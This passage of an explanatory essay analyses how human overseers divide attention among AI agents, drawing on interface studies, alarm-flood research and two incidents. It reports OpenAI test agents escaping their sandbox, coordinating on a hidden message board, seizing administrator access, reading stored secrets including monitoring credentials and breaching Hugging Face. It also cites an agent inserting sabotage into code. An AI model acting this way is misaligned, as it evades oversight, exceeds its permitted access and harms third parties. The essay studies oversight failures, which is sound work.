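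The researchers then asked 16 people to make short videos or build simple web tools with an agent. Each person did one task with the usual interface and one with Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. Sidecar follows the agent's work, lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, and suggests ideas. The user can ask Sidecar questions without disturbing the agent.

With the usual interface, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs. With Sidecar, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. Switching was more common in the video tasks, where the screen showed little more than a spinner. This would be expected under SEEV, since a spinner gives people little reason to expect new information.

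Participants' comments about leaving an agent are more relevant to an incident than these percentages. Pu and colleagues found that people who left an agent to do something else had two things to monitor, because the agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. One participant, who kept returning to check on the agent, described the result as "your vigilance is everywhere." This differs from the usual account of interruption, in which a person drops one task, takes up another and needs time on returning to remember where they were.

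Something similar could happen to an overseer in an emergency. Maria might spend part of her limited attention worrying about the refund agent without opening its log. She would learn nothing about refunds and work less well on the security problem. Rational inattention theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that attention always yields information. Nobody has measured how much capacity such worry uses up, but the possibility is a reason to want a reliable signal that an agent is waiting.

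Sidecar had drawbacks too. Participants' median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and many paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. Six people said Sidecar helped them discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. But the researchers planted no faults, so their results can't show whether people caught more mistakes overall. Participants also thought aloud and shared their screens with a researcher, which may have kept them more focused on the task than usual.

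### Supervising several agents at once

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Maria's situation. The researchers first interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents, most often three at a time. Ten of them arranged their screens to show every agent at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch. People often missed updates when they turned away from an agent even briefly, and one developer described missing alerts when absorbed in a single session.

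The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed the quickest response. Senders's theory suggests that this is because people's eyes follow change. A working agent keeps adding text to its window, so it would tend to draw more attention than an agent that has stopped to ask a question.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that helps divide work among agents, keeps summaries of what each has done and shows their status on a dashboard. An agent's card is blue while it works, turns yellow and blinks when it needs an answer, and turns green when it reports that it has finished. Sixteen developers each worked on one set of six coding tasks with the tool and another set without it, with up to 20 minutes for each set.

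| Measure | Source | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | Logs and recordings | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | Logs | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
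| Feeling in control of the agents | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeding in redirecting an agent | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The gains in output are solid for a small study because the researchers compared the recordings with the resulting code. The measures of awareness, however, are all self-reported. The two largest improvements are too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in knowing what each agent was doing is of borderline significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The changes in control and redirection could easily be due to chance.

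Opinions of this kind need caution because, in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who had missed a defect felt almost as sure as people who had fixed one. Participants in the ParallelPilot study may well have noticed more finished and stalled agents, since those agents' cards changed colour in front of them. It is unknown whether they noticed more mistakes, because the study didn't measure how accurately they checked the work or require them to review the code. When asked which set-up made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four preferred the tool and three preferred working without it.

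Some participants thought the tool made them check less. One said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply, and another found themselves "not thinking as hard". Participants also used some of the attention they saved to run more agents. That is good for output, but an overseer who uses a better dashboard to take on another agent may be no more prepared for an emergency than before.

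A dashboard like this would help Maria with some of her channels. If the stock agent stopped for an approval, its card would blink. But the refund agent never stopped, asked a question or reported an error, so its card would probably have stayed blue for the whole 48 minutes. The tool flags agents that have finished, failed, got stuck or asked for help, and an agent that does the wrong thing without any sign of trouble is in none of those states.

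Overseers do not always act on the signals they notice. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### An experiment that would measure neglect

Each of these studies leaves out part of Maria's situation. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults but gave people only one agent to supervise. Long and colleagues gave people several but didn't measure whether they found faults. Neither study tested what people miss on other agents when one becomes urgent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI "are yet to be understood", which is plainly true of oversight in an emergency.

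The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Each participant would supervise four agents doing unrelated jobs in two sessions of about an hour each. One agent would cause an emergency in one session, which would take perhaps 20 minutes to deal with, and behave normally in the other. Researchers would plant silent faults in the other three agents' work during the same 20 minutes of both sessions, then compare how many faults the participants found in each session.

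The researchers would have to choose at random when the emergency happened, rather than leave the timing to the participants or the agents. That would avoid the problem with Friday earnings announcements, where companies chose when to report and so spoiled the comparison. Because some faults are much easier to find than others, each fault would need to appear equally often in the emergency session and the ordinary one. Half the participants should have the emergency first, because practice or suspicion could otherwise hide the effect. In the Python experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

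As with Maria's nine approvals, the researchers couldn't tell from a count of missed faults alone whether people had neglected the faults or misjudged them. They would also need to record which logs people opened, and how long they spent on them, before and during the emergency.

Paying participants for each fault they find would help to identify tunnelling. If containing the emergency earned 50 points and finding a quiet fault earned 5, the researchers could estimate the value of an extra minute on the emergency and compare it with that of a minute on the other logs. Someone who kept working on the emergency long after the extra minutes had stopped earning much would be tunnelling, while someone who ignored the other logs because they were worth less would be doing sensible triage, even if they missed every fault.

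The session should continue for a while after the emergency ends, to show what overseers do next. They might return to neglected agents only when something draws them back, as investors seem to do with neglected news, or they might be unusually alert for a short time, as the Python results hint people may be after a failure. Another group of participants could face an emergency whose cause also affected one of the quiet agents, to see whether anyone checked that agent.

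The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people find 39% of the faults in the ordinary session and 20% during the emergency. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 86 faults in each kind of session, or 29 people with three faults per session. If detection fell only to 30%, they would need about 430 faults in each, or around 145 people. Both figures are approximate because they treat every fault as independent. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 non-pilots look for automation failures in a flight simulator with several windows, so a study of roughly this size is practical.

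An hour-long laboratory experiment can't reproduce the trust an overseer develops when an agent has worked well for months. If overseers become more complacent the longer an agent performs well, the experiment would understate how readily they stop monitoring their most reliable agents when something else goes wrong.

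## Two incidents in which many agents needed attention together

Nobody has run that experiment, but two real incidents shared some of its conditions. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had been seeing warning signs since late May. They investigated two of them but still didn't recognise the danger. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's self-driving taxis to send a surge of requests for human help. Waymo's staff, by contrast, could see that requests were arriving faster than they could answer them.

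### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to isolate them from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs in May 2026 began using this store as a message board, leaving notes there for each other.

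An internal team noticed an agent using the board late that month, and also saw agents on the internet without permission. The report doesn't name the team or say whom it told.

The next warning came on 27 June, during a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same account of both warnings, but takes it from OpenAI's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

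Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before that alert. Nothing in the report suggests that the responders discovered this on 27 June. The run continued, and the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July.

While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken control of it. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator access. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 on 6 July.

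The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise the board existed, or that communication between the agents was significant. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

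### The breach and the response

Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board.

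The agents posted about nine items a minute to the board, day and night, which was too fast for anyone to read them all. At ten seconds each, 70,000 items would take one person nearly five working weeks. METR had to delegate much of its own analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. But an overseer could have seen that something had gone wrong from a single message, because these agents should have had no contact with each other.

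The agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's report mentions no alert reaching its responders during those days. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some were credentials for the monitoring tool, so the responders' main source of warnings was at risk while they were still working out what the alert meant.

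The alert didn't mention Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. Once the two companies compared their findings, the connection was clear. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

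### Was attention the problem?

There are at least four possible explanations for this, and they fit different dates. Staff may have been overloaded. They may have looked at the evidence and made a bad decision. Different people may each have known part of what was happening. Or OpenAI may not have been monitoring this kind of work.

| Date | Attention taken elsewhere | A bad decision | Knowledge split between people | No suitable monitor |
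|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | No evidence | Unknown | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 27 June | No evidence | Fits | Fits in part | Doesn't fit |
| 5–6 July | Plausible | Fits in part | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 8–13 July | No evidence | Only the decision to resume tests | Fits in part | Fits |

The outage is the most likely case of an attention failure. A service that researchers used had stopped working, and the responders then discovered that the agents had administrator access to it. Both problems were urgent and had obvious remedies. The question of whether agents should have been writing to each other at all was less urgent, and nothing would visibly break if it waited until the following week.

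Something similar happened to the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 on 29 December 1972. As the plane approached Miami, the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to find out why. They didn't notice when the autopilot stopped holding that height. A chime sounded as the plane began to descend, and nobody reacted. An air traffic controller saw a low altitude on his radar and asked how things were going, but didn't mention the altitude. The plane crashed in the Everglades and 101 people died. The nose wheel had been down, and the bulbs in the light had burnt out.

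The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that preoccupation with the light had distracted the crew from their instruments for the last four minutes of the flight. The cockpit recording of the crew's conversation gave it good grounds for this conclusion. The crew also had a duty to watch the altimeter and would normally have done so.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable about 5 July. The report leaves out how many responders were working, what else they were handling, and whether anyone was following the agents' communications before the outage. If nobody was, the outage can't have caused neglect in the sense of reduced attention to a channel.

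The dates are weak circumstantial evidence for the attention explanation. The 27 June alert, the outage, the start of the repair on 5 July and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends, and 4 July is also a public holiday. The 19 July alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Many companies have fewer people on duty at such times, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

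On 27 June, the responders investigated the alert and found the message board, and OpenAI mentions no other emergency that day, so overload is a poor explanation for what happened. Still, the conclusion they reached could have led to neglect afterwards. In the rational inattention model, an overseer who wrongly believes that a channel is safe has no reason to keep checking it, so one mistaken judgement can lead to weeks of inattention.

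### The decision to let the run continue

On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and they judged that the test could continue. This may have seemed reasonable because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so a security alert traced to it is easy to explain as part of the test. If so, the staff were attentive enough but misunderstood what they saw, as Maria would have if she had read the refund log and mistaken the duplicate payments for corrections.

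Alternatively, OpenAI's staff may have understood the risk and accepted it because they were in a hurry. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company then added no further safeguards, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every such concern seriously.

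The emails show that executives had heard about weak monitoring and had a reason not to slow down. They don't show that the staff on call on 27 June knew about the emails, or kept the run going to meet a deadline. The complaint was also about monitoring in general, not the message board. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. A long history of complaints makes it more plausible that OpenAI knowingly accepted security risks, but it doesn't explain why one person made a particular decision that day.

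The decision is also hard to judge without knowing how often similar ones turned out well. Suppose responders trace 200 alerts to hacking tests and let every run continue, and one of those runs leads to a breach. With hindsight, that decision looks reckless, though it was the same as the other 199. Letting all the runs continue might still be a bad policy if a breach does more than 200 times as much harm as stopping a test unnecessarily. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

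### Who knew about the message board

By early July, three groups at OpenAI had come across the agents' activity. The team in May had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access. The responders on 27 June had seen the board and the agents' movement through the network. The responders on 5 July had found the administrator account, but their leaders didn't know about the board. Anyone who knew all of this would have had good reason to suspect that fixing one flaw wouldn't be enough, because the agents had already found several ways around their restrictions and could pass on what they learned.

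More attention from the leaders on 5 July would have helped only if it had led them to the people who knew. Split knowledge differs from neglect because an overseer can carefully study the channels she is monitoring and still miss what a colleague saw on another channel five weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, gives a simpler version, in which a team saw the activity in May and the leaders handling the July outage weren't aware of its significance. Its timeline of 16 events leaves out the alert of 27 June. On-call responders had found the message board eight days before the repair, so the information seems to have been lost within incident response as well as on the way there. A reader of the post alone would probably conclude that it had never reached the responders.

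The two documents also differ in how far they suggest that staff made a mistake. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the blog post says they "should have". The report's wording leaves open that staff made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, while the post comes closer to admitting an error, without saying whose.

### Monitoring that didn't cover the tests

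OpenAI already had programs, called chain-of-thought monitors, that could have checked the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The technical report says that OpenAI had focused these monitors on internal coding and not on research workloads. The blog post adds that they covered many of its most important training runs. Both say the monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the breach, so overseers had no output from them to neglect.

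Missing monitors are the best explanation for the silence between 8 and 13 July. Based on running its current monitors on old records, OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The team would probably have had time to act. The agents extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first commands there at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. If an alert had come at 04:38 and the responders had moved as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs at about 10:12.

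But they would also have had to recognise what the alert meant. On 27 June an alert reached responders, they traced it to the right test, and the test continued. The monitoring gap can't explain that, or the decision to resume testing after the repair. Better coverage would have given OpenAI another warning, perhaps a clearer one, since agents' written reasoning is harder to mistake for ordinary test activity than network traffic is.

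OpenAI doesn't rank these explanations and says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs. The published evidence is weakest for limited attention. OpenAI documents the decision of 27 June, the leaders' lack of knowledge and the missing monitors, but it can only be inferred that an outage or a thinly staffed weekend crowded out other work. That may still be true, because the responders could have been too busy on 5 July to ask questions that would have led them to the earlier findings. In that case, overload and split knowledge would both have contributed.

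### Waymo's blackout

It is much clearer that attention ran short at Waymo. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

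Waymo's cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and handled them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual, remote assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park the cars or send them back to the depot.

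The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours into the blackout. The sun set just before 5 PM that day, and an intersection without lights may be harder for a car to judge after dark, but this is a guess. The outage may also have reached more intersections by then.

A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. In a hypothetical example, remote assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive six, so most cars get a reply almost immediately. If requests double to twelve a minute, a fifth more than the assistants can handle, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting and the next one faces a delay of 11 minutes. On a real street, the waiting cars would also block others, some of which would then ask for help too.

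Demand rose so suddenly because the power failure gave many cars the same problem on the same evening. A small team could easily handle dark signals if they were independent faults scattered across the city and the year. An employer who planned staffing from average workload would have had no reason to expect such a sudden rise.

### How many cars stalled?

The figure of 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some accounts of the blackout appears to count stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing reports 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That averages about 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

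The figure of 1,593 is for stops, not unanswered requests. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't continue without outside help. Waymo says it can't always tell from its records whether a car needed help, and that the total includes cars held up by traffic or other drivers' erratic behaviour. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, which works out at no more than 63, including some that were parked out of the way.

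The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations, so these figures don't show how bad the delays were. A car that waited two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for an hour, and waits of less than two minutes don't count. Waymo also had an interest in making the disruption look manageable, and it told the regulator that the evening raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

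Waymo told the regulator that it couldn't speak for the experience of first responders that evening. It knows of two occasions when they took control of its cars and moved them manually.

The blackout is a clear case of overload but provides little evidence of neglect, because the slow channel was the one in demand. To find neglect, investigators would need to check cars outside the blackout area that also depended on remote assistants. If those cars waited longer than on an ordinary Saturday, the emergency took attention away from another part of the city. The filing gives no response times for those cars.

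### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

Waymo suspended its service within about an hour of the surge. The overload was easy to notice because Waymo's cars request help when they are unsure and wait for a reply, so when staff couldn't keep up, the cars stood in the street where anyone could see them. At OpenAI, 12 days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the discovery that they had attacked another company.

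OpenAI's agents were also stuck, in a sense. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Those that ran out of legitimate options tended to look for ways around the sandbox, and the longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to end up on the board. If they had stopped and reported that they couldn't finish, OpenAI would have seen a growing list of failed tasks instead of hearing nothing.

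Stopping isn't always the safer choice. A car that waits in a junction can delay an ambulance, and Waymo accepts that its waiting cars added to the congestion. If an ExploitGym agent had stalled, OpenAI would have lost a test result. The right default depends on how much harm a delay does, which can rise sharply when many agents stop together. One car waiting two minutes at a dark signal is a small nuisance, but dozens in the same district can jam the streets that repair crews need.

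More staff would have had different effects in the two cases. Another remote assistant at Waymo would have shortened the queue by answering more requests. At OpenAI, another responder on 5 July who didn't know about the earlier findings might only have got the rebuilt store online sooner, along with the tests.

### The limits of incident reports

Most of what is known about the responders comes from the companies that employed them. METR's investigation was independent, but it covered the agents' behaviour, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, the record may not show whether someone was too busy to think about a warning or considered it and dismissed it.

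Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. This describes the timeline fairly, but a list of missed chances makes the danger seem more obvious than it was at the time. Investigators who know the outcome can pick out three warnings in six weeks, but the staff received them among whatever other alerts and requests arrived, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others there were.

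Two incidents also cannot show how common such failures are. Both became public because something went visibly wrong. Nobody writes a report when an overseer neglects a log for an hour and the agent behaves perfectly, or when the agent makes a mistake that nobody discovers. Reports therefore provide almost no evidence of how often neglect is harmless or how often it does harm that goes unnoticed.

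OpenAI probably already has records that could settle part of the argument about its own case. The on-call logs for 27 June and 5 July should show how many other alerts were open, how long the responders spent on each, and whether anyone passed on the discovery of the message board. Overload is hard to defend as the reason the run continued if 27 June was a slow day, but if staff were handling a dozen other alerts, they may have had only a few minutes to make what now looks like a poor decision.

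## How alerts direct or waste attention

A warning is harder to pick out when many other alerts arrive with it. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff were receiving, but refineries and chemical plants have counted their alarms for decades because floods of alarms have contributed to serious accidents. Operators there have roughly the same job as Maria, letting a process run itself and depending on alarms to know where to look.

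### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation report, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 1997. The refinery had given 87% of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the labels gave the operators little help in choosing among them.

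HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the findings, says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a shut valve as open, the screens had no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms wouldn't have corrected the valve reading, but operators with time to think might have doubted it.

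People can also get used to ignoring alarms before an emergency begins. Explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The control room got 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

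The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. It counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

### Where the limits came from

Most plants follow either EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, or ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 was first published in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the 1999 edition set a target of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and rated two in that time as manageable and five as probably too many. For the first ten minutes after an upset, it rated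 fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. ISA's figures are similar.

These limits came more from industrial experience than from experiments. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of the EEMUA guide to a 1997 research report for HSE. He also follows one tool, a questionnaire on which operators rate how useful each alarm was, through later editions. The 1997 report called the questionnaire's scoring weights "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of the guide left out that caveat and added a target score, with a warning, gone by the third edition, that the target came from experience and not theory.

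Atkinson then tested the questionnaire by having 13 qualified operators rate the same 28 alarms in a simulator. Their agreement was 0.175, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8. An employer who plans to reduce alerts by asking overseers which ones are useless may therefore get very different answers, even from experienced people. The test doesn't affect the limits on alarm rates.

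Louisiana State University tested how alarm rates affect response times for the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment, in which students ran a simulated pipeline. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival reduced the delay.

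*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes a second experiment, in which professionals worked for an hour at a time with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that they took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, each ten minutes of alarms therefore took about 13 minutes to handle, and a queue began to form. The professionals kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. This is sensible if the priorities are right, but any serious fault labelled low-priority would have waited in the queue.

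The researchers drew different lessons from these results. In Chemical Processing, members of the research team describe the official limits as conservative. The 2015 journal article based on the first experiment recommends no more than one alarm a minute. These positions are compatible because operators in the experiments had little else to do, while operators in a real plant also have to find out what is wrong and talk to people.

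Even one alert a minute is probably far too many for a person overseeing agents. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, says that operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple, such as one that calls for starting a spare pump. Participants who found silent defects in the Python experiment spent 10.8 minutes on the task. If an alert about an agent takes that long to resolve, one overseer can't keep up with even one every ten minutes.

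An average alarm rate can also hide floods. An article from Emerson, a vendor, lists a typical target of one or two alarms per ten minutes and a separate target of spending less than 1% of the time in flood. Both are necessary because a control room with one alarm in most ten-minute periods and 100 in every hundredth period would average about two. That average meets the first target, even if the floods come during emergencies, when operators most need the alarms.

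### Unreliable alarms

Removing useless alarms slows the flow of alarms and raises the proportion that matter. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues separated these two effects in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. They had 45 people pick out target alarms from a scrolling list while doing a puzzle. A new alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of alarms were targets. Detection was worse at one alarm a second than at the slower rates, but the proportion of targets made no significant difference.

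Each of the nine groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Targets were also rare in every group, so the result doesn't show that people would treat an alert feed that is right 90% of the time like one that is right 10% of the time. Participants also had to classify every alarm, while an overseer who no longer trusts a feed can stop opening it.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect automated aid. They estimated that people do better without the aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. In *Separation Management* (2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally with 12 studies and got 65%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold is much less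 precise than readers might think from how often it is quoted as a rule.

"Reliability" here means the share of the aid's judgements that are correct, including when it correctly raises no alert. When faults are rare, almost any alert system scores well on this measure. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 agent actions, of which ten are faulty, and flags eight of the faulty actions and 40 sound ones. It judges 958 actions correctly, for a reliability of 96%, but only eight of its 48 alerts (17%) point to actual faults.

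Rein and colleagues studied a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, and found that its measured reliability depended on how they counted the times it was correctly silent. Its reliability was above the confidence interval if they counted these times generously, and below it if they counted none. They also looked for a minimum share of alerts that must be valid, which would have been more useful to an employer, but the studies were too inconsistent to provide one.

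*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research in which people kept depending on automation after it had become so unreliable that they would have done better to ignore it. So a poor alert feed can waste attention in two ways. Some overseers will chase its false alarms, and others will look at a log only when the feed alerts them and miss the faults it doesn't flag. The second mistake resembles the complacency seen in flight simulators.

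### False alarms in security centres

Security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, are probably the closest existing workplace to one where people oversee many AI agents. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The 99% in the title reflects how the job feels to practitioners and is not a measured error rate.

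Practitioners attributed most false alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers. In these cases, the detector correctly identifies the activity it was built to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the network. Engineers can't fix this by making the detector more accurate, because an attacker's scan may look the same. To tell the two apart, someone has to know what the organisation is doing that day.

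On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for ways to connect. The alert looked like a benign trigger because the sweep happened during a hacking test. Agents worsen the problem of benign triggers because they do many unusual things for legitimate purposes.

In medicine, where computers warn doctors about matters such as drug interactions, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. An overseer who dismisses 95% of her alerts may be exhausted, or those alerts may be worthless, and the dismissal rate alone can't show which. To find out, an employer could mix in test alerts with known answers and see whether she dismisses those too.

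### Withholding information from someone who wants it

If alerts compete for attention, an employer might help Maria by showing her fewer of them. It seems odd that an employer who shares her goals could get better decisions by withholding information, since she could always ignore what she didn't need.

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a sender who decides what information to make available and a rationally inattentive receiver who decides how much of it to process. Both want the receiver to choose well, but only the receiver bears the effort of processing. If there is a single issue to learn about, the sender should always reveal everything. With several issues, withholding information on some can lead the receiver to pay more attention to the others.

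Suppose Maria can send one engineer to fix one thing tonight. Checking the approval queue takes 10 points of effort and leads to a repair worth 60 on average. Checking the refund log takes 50 points of effort and leads to a repair worth 90. Checking both leads to a repair worth 100 rather than 150, because she has only one engineer. Net of effort, Maria gains 50 from checking the queue, 40 from checking the log, and 40 from checking both, so she checks only the queue. If her employer hides the queue, she checks the log, and the repair is worth 90 to the shop instead of 60.

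This can backfire. If the log took 95 points of effort, she would check neither, and the shop would get nothing. The sender needs to know how the receiver will respond, which is hard for someone designing an alert system to know.

The gain from hiding a channel also depends on Maria and her employer disagreeing about effort. If her attention were fixed and she used it exactly as her employer wished, hiding a channel could only remove an option she might need.

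A simpler reason to filter alerts is that someone usually has to look at an alert to find out that it's useless. The theory assumes that people can skip useless information without effort.

### What a filter gains and what it hides

Suppose 200 alerts arrive in a shift and two are real. A reviewer who reads all 200 catches 30% of the real ones, while a reviewer with only 20 to read catches 90% of the real ones among them. A filter cuts the 200 to 20 and keeps 90% of the real ones.

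| | Alerts to read | Real alerts among them | Share caught | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Filter | 20 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 |

With these invented numbers, the filter could discard almost two thirds of the real alerts before the reviewer did worse than with no filter. But if the reviewer caught more than 81% of real alerts when reading all 200, they would do better without the filter.

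A tired reviewer misses alerts more or less at random, while a bad filter makes the same mistake every time, and averages don't show this difference. If a fault sets off an alert every day, a tired reviewer will probably catch it eventually. With a 30% chance each day, the reviewer has a 97% chance of catching it within ten days. But if a filter wrongly discards that kind of alert, the fault stays hidden until someone checks the discarded alerts.

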